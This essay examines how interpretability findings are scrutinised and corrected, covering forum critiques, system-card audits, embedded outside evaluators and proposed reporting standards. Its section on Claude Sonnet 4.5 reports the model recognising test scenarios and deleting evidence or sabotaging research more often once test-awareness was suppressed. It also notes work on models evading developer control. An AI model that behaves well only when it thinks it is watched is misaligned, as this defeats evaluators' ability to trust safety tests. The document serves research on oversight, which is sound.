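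Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supported the change with an example from Anthropic. Researchers studying whether a Claude Sonnet model knew it was being tested had made more progress by adding a direction to its activations than by using more complex methods. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda now thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead, because he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

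The two revisions rest on different kinds of evidence. The team tested sparse autoencoders on a task where they could have outperformed a simple baseline, and they did worse. This result counts against using them for that task, but it does not show that their features are meaningless or that they would do worse on every task. The change of strategy rests mainly on an argument about how researchers should spend their time. A few cases where simple methods did better cannot establish that full understanding is out of reach.

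One commenter on the announcement objected that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful, citing Newton and Darwin. The team had partly allowed for this by recommending curiosity-driven projects with a time limit, followed by a proxy task to check whether the idea helps. This is a sensible compromise for a company team, though a time limit does not suit work that develops as slowly as Darwin's did.

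### The neuron for cars and cats

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, changed his mind in the other direction. He had co-written *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a well-known Distill article on the neurons of Inception v1, an image classifier. One neuron responded to both cats and the fronts of cars, and researchers have often used it as an example of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts. Such mixing is a common reason for thinking that networks are hard to read and for building tools such as sparse autoencoders.

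In October 2026 MIT Technology Review covered a 26,000-word blog post in which Cammarata reconsidered this neuron. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of that article, he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, it has one meaning that people had missed. He also argues that researchers have misread structures that have their own logic, and that large language models may be easier to understand than people thought. One researcher called the post a major moment in scientific history.

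Others were less impressed by the post. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who also co-wrote the reply about patching, thought it amounted to little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the post gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

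Cammarata's claim about the one neuron is easy to test. A researcher could show the network V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars, then cats and cars from angles where no V is visible. If the neuron responded only to the V shapes, Cammarata would be right about this neuron. But the test would not show how many other neurons have a similar explanation, or whether the same approach works in a language model. Arora and colleagues found that small sets of ordinary neurons can account for some language-model behaviours, which gives him some support, but they did not claim that every neuron has a single meaning.

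In October, Cammarata's case for modern language models still rested mostly on argument. He said that he and his colleagues planned to publish technical results soon, and acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it was unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Until those results are out, the essay is a reason to run experiments, but its popularity is very weak evidence that its claims are correct.

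### Where corrections appear

A correction helps a later reader only if that reader comes across it, and the different venues handle this very differently.

| Venue | How authors usually correct something | What a later reader can miss |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | They post a new numbered version, and the old ones stay available | What changed, unless the authors explain it |
| Forum | They edit the post or add a note marked "edit", and readers comment below | Unmarked edits, and criticism far down the page |
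| Company website | The company changes the page or adds a dated note | Any change that the company does not mention |
| Conference proceedings | They usually leave the published file as it is | Fixes that exist only in the arXiv version |
| Journal | The journal publishes a correction, an expression of concern or a retraction | The problem itself, for as long as the editors take to act |

The conference version of the refereed paper on patching has an error in the caption of its main results table. According to the caption, a higher percentage means a *less* successful patch and 100% means no change, but in the text, a patch that changes nothing scores zero. Someone who relied on the caption would conclude that the patch in the residual stream had failed badly and that patching all the layer 8 neurons had worked, the reverse of what the team found. The arXiv preprint has the correct caption,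 but the peer-reviewed copy on the conference's website still has the mistake.

The reply by Wu and colleagues contains a smaller correction, a footnote labelled "Author correction" clarifying that the paper counts layers from zero, so "layer 8" is the ninth. Miscounting layers by one could easily make a replication fail. The label helpfully shows readers that the authors changed something, but it is undated.

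The fix for CCS is harder to find because Farquhar and colleagues explain the lopsided loss in an appendix to their own paper. A programmer who copies the formula from the original CCS paper will copy the flaw too.

Journals have the most formal correction system, with notices that identify the paper and the error, but they can be slow, as the Vioxx case shows. Corrections on arXiv are much faster and the old versions stay available, but authors can change a central claim without drawing attention to it. Lederman and Mahowald handled this better by explaining in their later version why they had changed their interpretation.

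### Attempts to organise forum review

LessWrong has tried to make review more regular by holding an annual review since December 2019. Users nominate posts from the previous calendar year, review them and vote on which have lasting value. The delay is useful because other people may have tried to build on a finding by then. For example, a reviewer of a post about CCS could have considered a year of experiments that were not available to referees when the paper came out.

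The annual review covers everything on the site, from AI to personal habits, and a post that interests nobody gets no review. The votes also measure how valuable people found a post rather than whether it is correct. A clear, influential post with a mathematical mistake could do well, and a careful report of a failed replication might receive no nominations.

In early 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret began a trial that was closer to peer review. They planned to review Alignment Forum posts in depth, ask authors and readers whether the reviews had helped, and use what they learned to write guidelines for an official process. They reviewed one post about how much computing power advanced AI might need and one about teaching norms to machines, but neither was about interpretability. Three volunteers could not have kept up with a busy forum for long, because a thorough review can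 take days and earns the reviewer little credit.

### Attention, replies and forgotten critiques

Critics choose what to criticise, so some findings get much more scrutiny than others. CCS attracted several careful critiques because many people were excited about it, and Cammarata's essay drew responses from leading researchers because it was widely shared. Most findings never receive this kind of scrutiny, so a lack of critical comments may mean only that nobody competent has checked the work.

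The people best able to criticise a method often have a stake in it. Wu and Geiger had helped develop DAS, so they had both the expertise to answer Makelov and a reason to defend the method. This is a smaller problem in public than in an anonymous report, because readers know who is writing and can check the argument. It also helps if more than one side examines a critique. The faulty footnote about rescaling appeared in a paper whose authors had received feedback from all three of the people they were criticising, and thank them for it.

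Authors do not have to answer their critics. In both of the main cases here they chose to engage before the critics had finished writing, but these were small groups of researchers who mostly knew each other's work. A company that has already released a product has less reason to discuss a flaw in the research behind it. A critic on LessWrong cannot attach an unanswered objection to a report on a company's website, as Distill's editors could in the margin of an article.

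Lan and colleagues observe that useful criticism is often "buried, scattered" across forums, social media and private messages, where it mostly reaches people who already follow the right researchers. Some of it may also be deleted.

Specialists can miss forum posts too, as the research on CCS shows. When Canavan and colleagues tested methods on unbalanced data in 2026, they wrote that they knew of no earlier work on the problem in settings without labelled answers. The forum post on unbalanced labels had demonstrated the problem for CCS in 2023, with the finding in its title. One of the co-authors had even published a critique of CCS on the same forum. A regulator or a company's safety reviewer would have little chance of finding a post that he and his colleagues missed.

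## Who checks interpretability evidence used to argue that a model is safe?

The company that makes the model does most of the checking. When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document about how they tested it. Some also publish risk reports, which argue that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic began using interpretability findings in its system cards in September 2025. Outside experts now see more of what companies do internally, but their best-documented reviews cover evidence other than interpretability.

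### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believed was the first audit of a leading language model's internals before release. Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that a scenario looked like a test, and it rarely did anything harmful in those cases. Its good results might therefore overstate how well it would behave in ordinary use. The model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody could tell this from its output.

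The researchers investigated this in three steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from a middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On scenarios designed to tempt the model, several features related to fake or fictional content were among the ten that had increased most.
2. They chose 14 directions that might represent recognition of a test. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders. The other four came from pairs of phrases, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".
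3. They pushed the model's activations away from each direction and ran the scenarios again.

Sonnet 4.5 normally misbehaved in none of 100 artificial scenarios where it could gain by doing something wrong, such as deleting evidence. Suppressing the most effective directions raised the rate of misbehavior to 8–9%, while suppressing most of the others gave rates between 0% and 5%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised Sonnet 4.5's rate from zero to a few percent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. The rate for Sonnet 4.5 stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime, even with suppression.

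Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests explained some, but not all, of its improvement over earlier models. The researchers found no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception, but called the supporting experiments "far from airtight". They deserve credit for publishing a result that makes the company's own behavioural tests less reassuring.

The audit included a kind of null baseline. Pushing the model away from ten randomly chosen features produced no misbehaviour, so strong disturbance alone does not explain the effect. But with only ten random directions, the formula that Méloux and colleagues recommend cannot give a *p* below 1/11, or about 0.09, for any single direction. Several chosen directions had an effect, which makes the overall result more convincing than a single *p* of 0.09. The random features were also matched in strength only to the other chosen features,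 so they are a weaker comparison for the four directions that came from phrases.

Two things weaken the comparison with Sonnet 4. In the first set of scenarios, Sonnet 4.5's 8 or 9 cases in 100 after suppression are too close to Sonnet 4's 11 in 100 to establish that Sonnet 4.5 was still better. Anthropic also tuned the suppression strength "ad hoc", aiming for the largest effect that did not garble the model's output.

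The evidence also depends heavily on how the features were labelled. A language model labelled most of them, but people labelled the ones they found interesting, including the four that first suggested the model under study was recognising tests. In the lists of fastest-growing features, these four appeared alongside others with no obvious connection to testing, such as fragments of words and colons in data files. A sceptic would want someone to label the features without knowing which had increased.

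Neel Nanda objected that the intervention in the later blackmail experiment may only stop the model from writing words such as "fake". The same objection applies here, though one example in the system card helps to answer it. Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test, but it deleted them when the researchers suppressed a direction related to testing. However, Anthropic acknowledged that the suppression might have damaged the model's reasoning. When the researchers ran an earlier version of the model without intervening, four of the features predicted its good and bad behaviour only slightly better than chance.

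Outsiders can check part of this evidence. Anthropic printed the paired phrases in full, so anyone can try them on an open-weight model. Anyone with access to Sonnet 4.5 can also count how often it mentions being in a test. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, examined the model before release and also found it more aware of its situation than earlier models. But Anthropic says that when the institute prompted models to identify tests, Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at it compared with its predecessors.

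But these were tests of behaviour. Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the features or repeat the suppression on Sonnet 4.5 without the company's help. In the system card, Anthropic labelled the evaluations that outside groups had carried out, and the audit of the model's internals was not one of them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview also contains an analysis of the model's internals. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that analysis, explains that the company trained a sparse autoencoder about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. To find the features that mattered, the researchers used gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each feature would alter the output. The features had names such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

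Anthropic used these methods to explain why the model behaved as it did, which depends more on accurate labels than the Sonnet 4.5 audit did. If "avoiding suspicion" were active while a model broke a rule, a reader might conclude that the model was hiding something rather than making a mistake. A gradient can support the claim that the feature influenced the output, but it cannot show that the label is right, because a feature that responds to crime novels or security reports might get the same label. To check the label, an outsider would need to see many passages that activate the feature, including weak and puzzling cases.

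Another result in the same part of the card is much easier to check, because anyone who can send prompts to the model could repeat the test. Anthropic tested whether its models rate a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, another page of the outside summary, Mythos Preview favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

### Why ordinary scrutiny is harder here

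Critics of activation patching and contrast-consistent search could run the methods themselves. To check the interpretability evidence in a system card, a critic would need the model's parameters, the trained sparse autoencoder and often the test scenarios. An open-weight model is a poor substitute because the card's claim is about one particular model.

Release dates make this worse by leaving outsiders little time to check. Anthropic thanked outside testers of Sonnet 4.5 for sharing results "often with a very rapid turnaround". Apollo Research writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before the public did. Checking a difficult interpretability finding can take months, as the dispute over rearrangements did.

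The researchers also work for the company whose product they are judging. Their conclusions may still be correct. Courts that accepted developers' own studies of DNA software did so partly because outsiders could test the programs, but nobody outside the company has a comparable way to test a claim about a closed model's features.

### What METR has found at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it shows the evidence to outside experts, who publish their conclusions. The team has six members and can publish without Anthropic's approval, according to EconoTimes'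 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Anthropic can require redactions in certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in them.

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For its first review, METR (2025) saw redacted and unredacted drafts and asked for more evidence. Both the report and the review changed several times as a result. A journal referee would rarely get as much material as METR had for a later review, when it read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

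In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with its conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Reviewers of interpretability evidence should also judge the evidence separately from the conclusion, since a model can be safe even if the account of its features is wrong.

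METR's reports also show what outsiders lose when evidence is confidential. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose this, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions mattered much less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated in that report that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

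Even partial disclosure can correct a public statement. Anthropic had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the company might plausibly have exceeded it. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A similar check on a system card might reveal that researchers had tried a dozen features and described only the three that gave the clearest results.

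These criticisms concern a survey and estimates of research speed. They are good evidence that METR can find weaknesses in a company's argument, but they don't show how well it would judge a sparse autoencoder.

METR's independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the nonprofit has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw its authority at any time, and that its people are too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The ties are a serious concern, particularly for judgement calls such as what to name a feature. But they had evidently not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic, because it had already published its finding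 that the company's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic's power to withdraw METR's authority is the stronger objection.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside groups in November 2026. The company can ask the groups to redact confidential information or delay publication. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot seemed much more restrictive. Transluce, one of the four groups, confirms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

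The groups have different tasks, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from the announcements:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Two public reports; OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
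| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitoring is planned | METR sets its own priorities within the run that OpenAI selected |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation | No payment; no published results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

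Only Goodfire's task explicitly involves interpretability, and it is helping OpenAI use interpretability rather than checking a claim OpenAI has made publicly. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Anthropic has also invested in Goodfire, and The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI explored buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. Goodfire may do excellent work for OpenAI, but a regulator would have reason to want a second opinion on any safety claim that came out of that work.

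The other assessors have relevant expertise. Transluce researchers repeated Anthropic's Dallas case study with ordinary neurons, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, replicated some of Anthropic's results on superposition in 2022. But Transluce has access to a model's written reasoning and to transcripts of earlier tests, and its announcement does not mention activations. It can ask for more access, and it will publicly report any request that OpenAI refuses.

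Some of the terms are better than a typical journal's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. If OpenAI will not formally confirm something an employee told the team, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body other than the company's management will see all of its evidence. Transluce planned to start its six weeks in early December, so its findings are unlikely to appear before 2027.

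### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to setting a scientific standard. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Its safety chapter commits signatories to rigorous evaluations of the most capable models, with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Signatories also commit to using qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company has searched and found nobody suitable.

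These standards apply to model evaluations in general, and the code does not prescribe null baselines or any other test specific to interpretability. They could still be useful. For the Sonnet 4.5 audit, internal validity would include whether suppressing a direction did anything besides hide the test from the model. External validity would include whether results from artificial scenarios hold in real use, a limitation Anthropic itself raises. Reproducibility would be hard to establish while the strength of the suppression depends on one team's judgement.

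California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that includes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It could comply by truthfully reporting that none were. The law lets developers redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions.

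Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. How well these audits check interpretability evidence will depend largely on whether auditors assess the science behind a claim or only whether the company followed its own procedures, since a company could follow them and still mislabel a feature.

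### Confidential review or publication?

Confidential reviewers can find problems that outsiders cannot. METR learned how Anthropic's private estimate differed from its public statement because it read both. An embedded reviewer could rerun the Sonnet 4.5 audit with a hundred random directions instead of ten, or label the features without knowing which ones mattered. The reviewer could also ask which experiments the company had left out.

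However, a small team can miss the same problems as the company. In the dispute over rearrangements, a third team could correct the first two only because they had published everything needed to repeat their work. Outsiders cannot check confidential evidence this way unless the company invites them. METR acknowledged in November that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Wider criticism helps most in such cases, because someone else may think of a test that distinguishes between the interpretations.

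Secrecy is also easier to justify for some kinds of evidence. METR's assessment of research speed relied on many details of training, which could help competitors. Interpretability findings about safety often require less secrecy. Anthropic could publish the passages behind a feature's label and the results for every direction it tried and every random control without releasing Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders could then check the reasoning and statistics, while an embedded reviewer confirmed that the published data matched what the model did.

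According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI platform Hugging Face, said that evaluators need the right expertise as well as access, that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that reproducing a test may require a model's parameters. A reviewer who works on site at the company but has no experience of activation patching could easily approve the kind of misleading result that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2.

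## What standards have been proposed for findings that no journal has reviewed?

Several researchers have proposed rules that would help reviewers know which mistakes to look for in methods they have never used, such as activation patching. A new journal has also begun inviting papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. There is some evidence for a few of these ideas from other fields, but hardly any from interpretability itself.

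### Reviewing a study after publication

Lan and colleagues make the most ambitious proposal, in a peer-reviewed paper published in the proceedings of a language-processing conference in July 2026. They want researchers to keep reviewing a study after publication, on a shared website that would work alongside journals and conferences.

The website would hold results that rarely get their own paper, such as failed replications, small corrections and half-finished experiments. Lan and colleagues give the example of a LessWrong comment in which a researcher retested the Mary-and-John circuit with causal scrubbing, which swaps activations in every way that the proposed explanation implies should make no difference. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the model's original preference for the right name, a less favourable result than the first paper's, though the commenter was unsure how to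 interpret the numbers. Someone may have resolved the discrepancy since, but people who read only the first paper won't know about it.

Users could post under their own names or anonymously, and readers could choose to see only comments from verified experts. Reviewers would build a public record of their reviews, which might eventually help them find work. The site would not accept or reject papers.

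Users would draw up guidelines from these discussions. Anyone could propose a rule, such as running a particular test on every circuit, and others would argue for or against it with evidence. The rule would stay open to revision, and an auditor or regulator could read the arguments before adopting it.

Users would also link each claim to the plots, experiments and assumptions that support it. If someone refuted an assumption, the site would mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert anyone following those claims. This could have helped with contrast-consistent search, where Canavan's team missed a forum post about unbalanced answers. The post would have been harder to overlook on a page that listed the method's assumptions.

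Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could trace many of these links and that software could calculate how well supported each claim is. One option, probabilistic soft logic, gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and finds the values that best fit a set of weighted rules. The results would depend on which links and rules people had entered, so a score such as 0.83 could look much more objective than it was. Lan and colleagues treat such scores only as suggestions for people to check.

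### Auditing a patching experiment

The paper uses activation patching to show why guidelines have to be detailed. The researcher starts with a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted version, on which it doesn't. For a component *k*, the patching score is

Δ(*k*) = *F*(corrupted run with *k*'s clean activation) − *F*(corrupted run),

where *F* measures the output, for example how strongly the model prefers the right answer. A large score means that *k*'s clean activation brings back some of the behaviour.

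Researchers often combine the high-scoring components into a circuit, but high scores don't show that the circuit needs all of them. Lan and colleagues therefore add a minimality condition. If *E*(*C*) is the mismatch between the behaviour of circuit *C* and that of the whole model, then

*E*(*C* without *k*) > *E*(*C*) for every component *k* in *C*.

In other words, removing any one component must make the match worse.

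A two-part network in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why a high score is not enough. Either part, A or B, can make the output 1 on its own. Suppose the clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0. Patching either part into the corrupted run changes the output from 0 to 1, so both parts get the highest possible score. But A alone reproduces the network's behaviour on both inputs, so the circuit that contains A and B is not minimal. The circuit that contains only A is minimal, although it leaves out half of the mechanism.

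A circuit that is too large can also meet the condition. If two components add errors that cancel, removing either one makes the match worse, but removing both does not.

The guidelines therefore ask for several other checks:

- prompts of several kinds, including some that the researchers did not use to find the circuit;
- corrupted prompts that still read like normal text, because strange inputs can produce misleading scores;
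- more than one measure of the output;
- a null baseline, such as a random network;
- repeats with different random seeds, and with different choices where two components tie for removal.

Lan and colleagues then imagine an audit of a medical study. A model reads short patient descriptions and labels a case urgent if the description suggests a heart attack, and researchers have used patching to find the components responsible. The auditors keep the model version, code and prompts fixed. They confirm that the corrupted descriptions read naturally and make the model less likely to answer "urgent". They also find similar effects on new prompts.

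They then notice that the researchers measured only the probability of "urgent". When the auditors instead measure the gap between the model's raw scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have little effect or a negative one. Suppose the model gives each label a probability of 20% and other words the remaining 60%. If a patch cuts the other words to 20%, each label can rise to 40%. The probability of "urgent" has doubled, but the gap between the two labels' scores is still zero. The auditors conclude that nobody should use the study for clinical decisions until the researchers have repeated it with a better measure, registered in advance.

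This example is useful because rerunning the code would not have exposed the mistake, but it is an invented case with one clear error and an obvious remedy. In the real dispute over Makelov's patching experiments, critics objected to the kind of measure that these auditors prefer, because the gap between two answers can shrink by a large percentage while the model still gives the same answer. An auditor would do better to ask both how much the gap shrinks and whether the model's answer changes.

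Lan and colleagues also had a language model assess a simple account of the Mary-and-John circuit against ten criteria. The model marked eight as satisfied. The two it marked as missing were repeats with different random seeds and an exploration of ties. Because the model had only the written account, the assessment covered whether the account mentioned a check but not whether anyone had done the check properly.

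### Objections to common standards

Some researchers might argue that if changing a feature reliably steers a model, it may not matter whether the explanation is right. Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define "reliably", and that a benchmark may not resemble real use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a test of usefulness can also mislead if it has no null baseline. These are good replies, but they support better tests of usefulness as much as they support guidelines about explanations.

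Another worry is that standards would restrict research or impose arbitrary thresholds. Lan and colleagues want only minimal rules, each with a justification, and would have users remove any that prove arbitrary. If researchers could not carry out a check for technical reasons, auditors would treat the claim as more uncertain instead of rejecting it. This flexibility is sensible, but a busy regulator may still accept any claim that passes a short checklist. Lan and colleagues warn that passing one could give a false sense of rigour.

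Another objection is that the field may be too young for standards, or change too fast. Lan and colleagues answer that early drafts would at least reveal where researchers disagree, and that the field will be harder to organise once it has grown. They expect general methods such as activation patching to last, much as good programming habits outlast particular tools. The field's history partly supports this. Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after only a few years, so detailed rules for them could have become outdated quickly. But the null baseline that researchers applied to saliency maps in 2018 was just as useful for sparse autoencoders in 2025.

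A more serious problem, which Lan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the platform has no users yet. They hope to test the idea through surveys and workshops. The platform's public record of reviews might attract some people, but the three volunteers who tried to review Alignment Forum posts in 2021 covered very few. Lan and colleagues say that nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice, so this one can't be relied on yet.

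### Rules from other fields

Other fields have tried simpler reforms that don't require a new platform. Each would expose some, but not all, of the problems that interpretability researchers have run into.

| Requirement | A problem it could expose | A problem it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the referees' reports with the paper | A title that goes further than the referees would, such as Anthropic's "global workspace" | A mistake that no referee noticed |
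| Register the plan before the experiment | An intervention strength chosen because it gave the largest effect | A misleading measure chosen in advance |
| Release the code and data | A correlation calculated from only the first 20 examples | Two explanations that fit the same measurements |
| Run a null baseline | A probe that does just as well on a random network | A circuit that leaves out a backup component |
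| State the assumptions | A method that works only if "yes" and "no" are correct about equally often | A false assumption that everyone in the field accepts |

**Open refereeing.** Since 2023 the biology journal *eLife* has published every paper it reviews, together with the reviews, even if the referees thought the work was weak. Editors choose which submissions to send for review, and authors decide when to stop revising. Timothy Behrens, the editor-in-chief, explained the change to Frankel (2025) in *Rethinking Gatekeeping in Science*, saying he had hated rejecting papers after months of review because referees found them sound but "a bit boring".

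*eLife* lost its impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, because of the change. The company that calculates it objected that papers might not have passed peer review. The journal now publishes about two thirds as many papers as before. Behrens told Frankel that the papers' quality is, if anything, higher than ever, but he gave no count of errors the new system had caught.

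Interpretability researchers would probably mind losing an impact factor less, since many of them already publish outside journals. Behrens also reported that biologists who work closely with computer science are very comfortable with *eLife*'s approach. For a laboratory report, that approach would combine the signed or public criticism that Anthropic already invites with an editor who chooses the critics. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* also considers papers already on arXiv, but it can reject them, which gives authors a stronger reason to narrow their claims.

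**Preregistration** means publicly committing to a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. In a registered report, referees also assess this plan beforehand. According to *Preregistration in practice*, one comparison of psychology papers found positive results in 44% of registered reports and 96% of papers without preregistration. Two broader comparisons found smaller gaps, of 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%. The gaps may arise because preregistration stops researchers from reporting only the analyses that worked, or because researchers preregister when they are less sure of the answer.

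Medicine shows a similar pattern. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. A public US register of trials opened in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 showed a significant benefit. Null results became more common afterwards, though other things changed besides registration.

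There is also some evidence that such rules do not make research less creative. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and saw no difference in novelty.

AI experiments may need preregistration more than most, because a researcher can cheaply try hundreds of versions. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate towards it. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, which varied the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers, among other things, the results ranged from strong anchoring to its opposite. A researcher could have picked three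 models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

Vaccaro studied what models write rather than their internals, but interpretability researchers have just as many choices to make, such as the layer, intervention strength, prompts and measure. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tuned the strength to get the largest effect that left the output readable. Vaccaro's template would require researchers to disclose such pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried, and to state which analyses are exploratory. An interpretability team could explore first, then register its choices and test them on new prompts.

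Cheating is also easier when experiments are quick to run. With an open-weight model, a researcher could run the whole experiment in an afternoon and register a plan for it the next day, as if it had not yet been run. A company could avoid suspicion by registering its tests with an outside body before it finishes training the model.

Released code lets other people find mistakes, but somebody has to run it, and most of the projects that Bai and colleagues tested had reproducibility problems. Common software could reduce trivial failures. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework that covers a whole experiment, from loading the model to evaluating an intervention, and uses it to reproduce two established studies. This shows that the framework can work, but it doesn't show that requiring it would make findings more reliable.

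The evidence for null baselines comes from interpretability research itself, where they have exposed weak results from saliency maps, probes and automated feature scores. They also need little extra computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that methods applied to a finished model need no retraining, and that researchers can reuse stored activations to estimate uncertainty. It recommends several kinds of baseline because they rule out different explanations. For instance, scrambling a single block of the network tests something different from scrambling all of it. If a standard required a baseline without specifying which kind, researchers could choose the easiest one to beat.

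In 2001 biologists published MIAME, a list of the minimum information that others need to interpret and repeat a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. Lan and colleagues cite it as a precedent for reporting rules but give no evidence that it improved the research.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that authors state whether a claim is causal, how the evidence supports it and which assumptions it requires. They also want authors to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if the main ones were false. For activation patching, one assumption is that the patch doesn't switch on a pathway the model normally leaves unused. Makelov's team showed that this assumption can be false, and someone might have tested it sooner if earlier papers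 had stated it.

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Five of the papers treated a good score, such as a circuit's ability to reproduce the model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true. However, one person did the coding, and the papers were not a random sample. Two people then coded 30 papers and also found no such section, but they saw only basic details such as titles and abstracts, where one would not be expected to appear. The audit shows that leading papers have omitted these statements, but not how common the problem is or whether disclosure would fix it.

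### A new journal for alignment research

In 2026, the Alignment Journal began inviting selected authors to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It requires a preprint, so authors make their work public before referees approve it. It particularly welcomes negative results, including refutations of published work.

The Alignment Journal tentatively plans to pay each reviewer roughly $500 to $2,000, depending on the paper's length and the review's quality and speed. Researchers could volunteer to review papers that interest them. Reviewers would stay anonymous while they discussed a paper with its authors, but the journal would normally name them if it accepted the paper.

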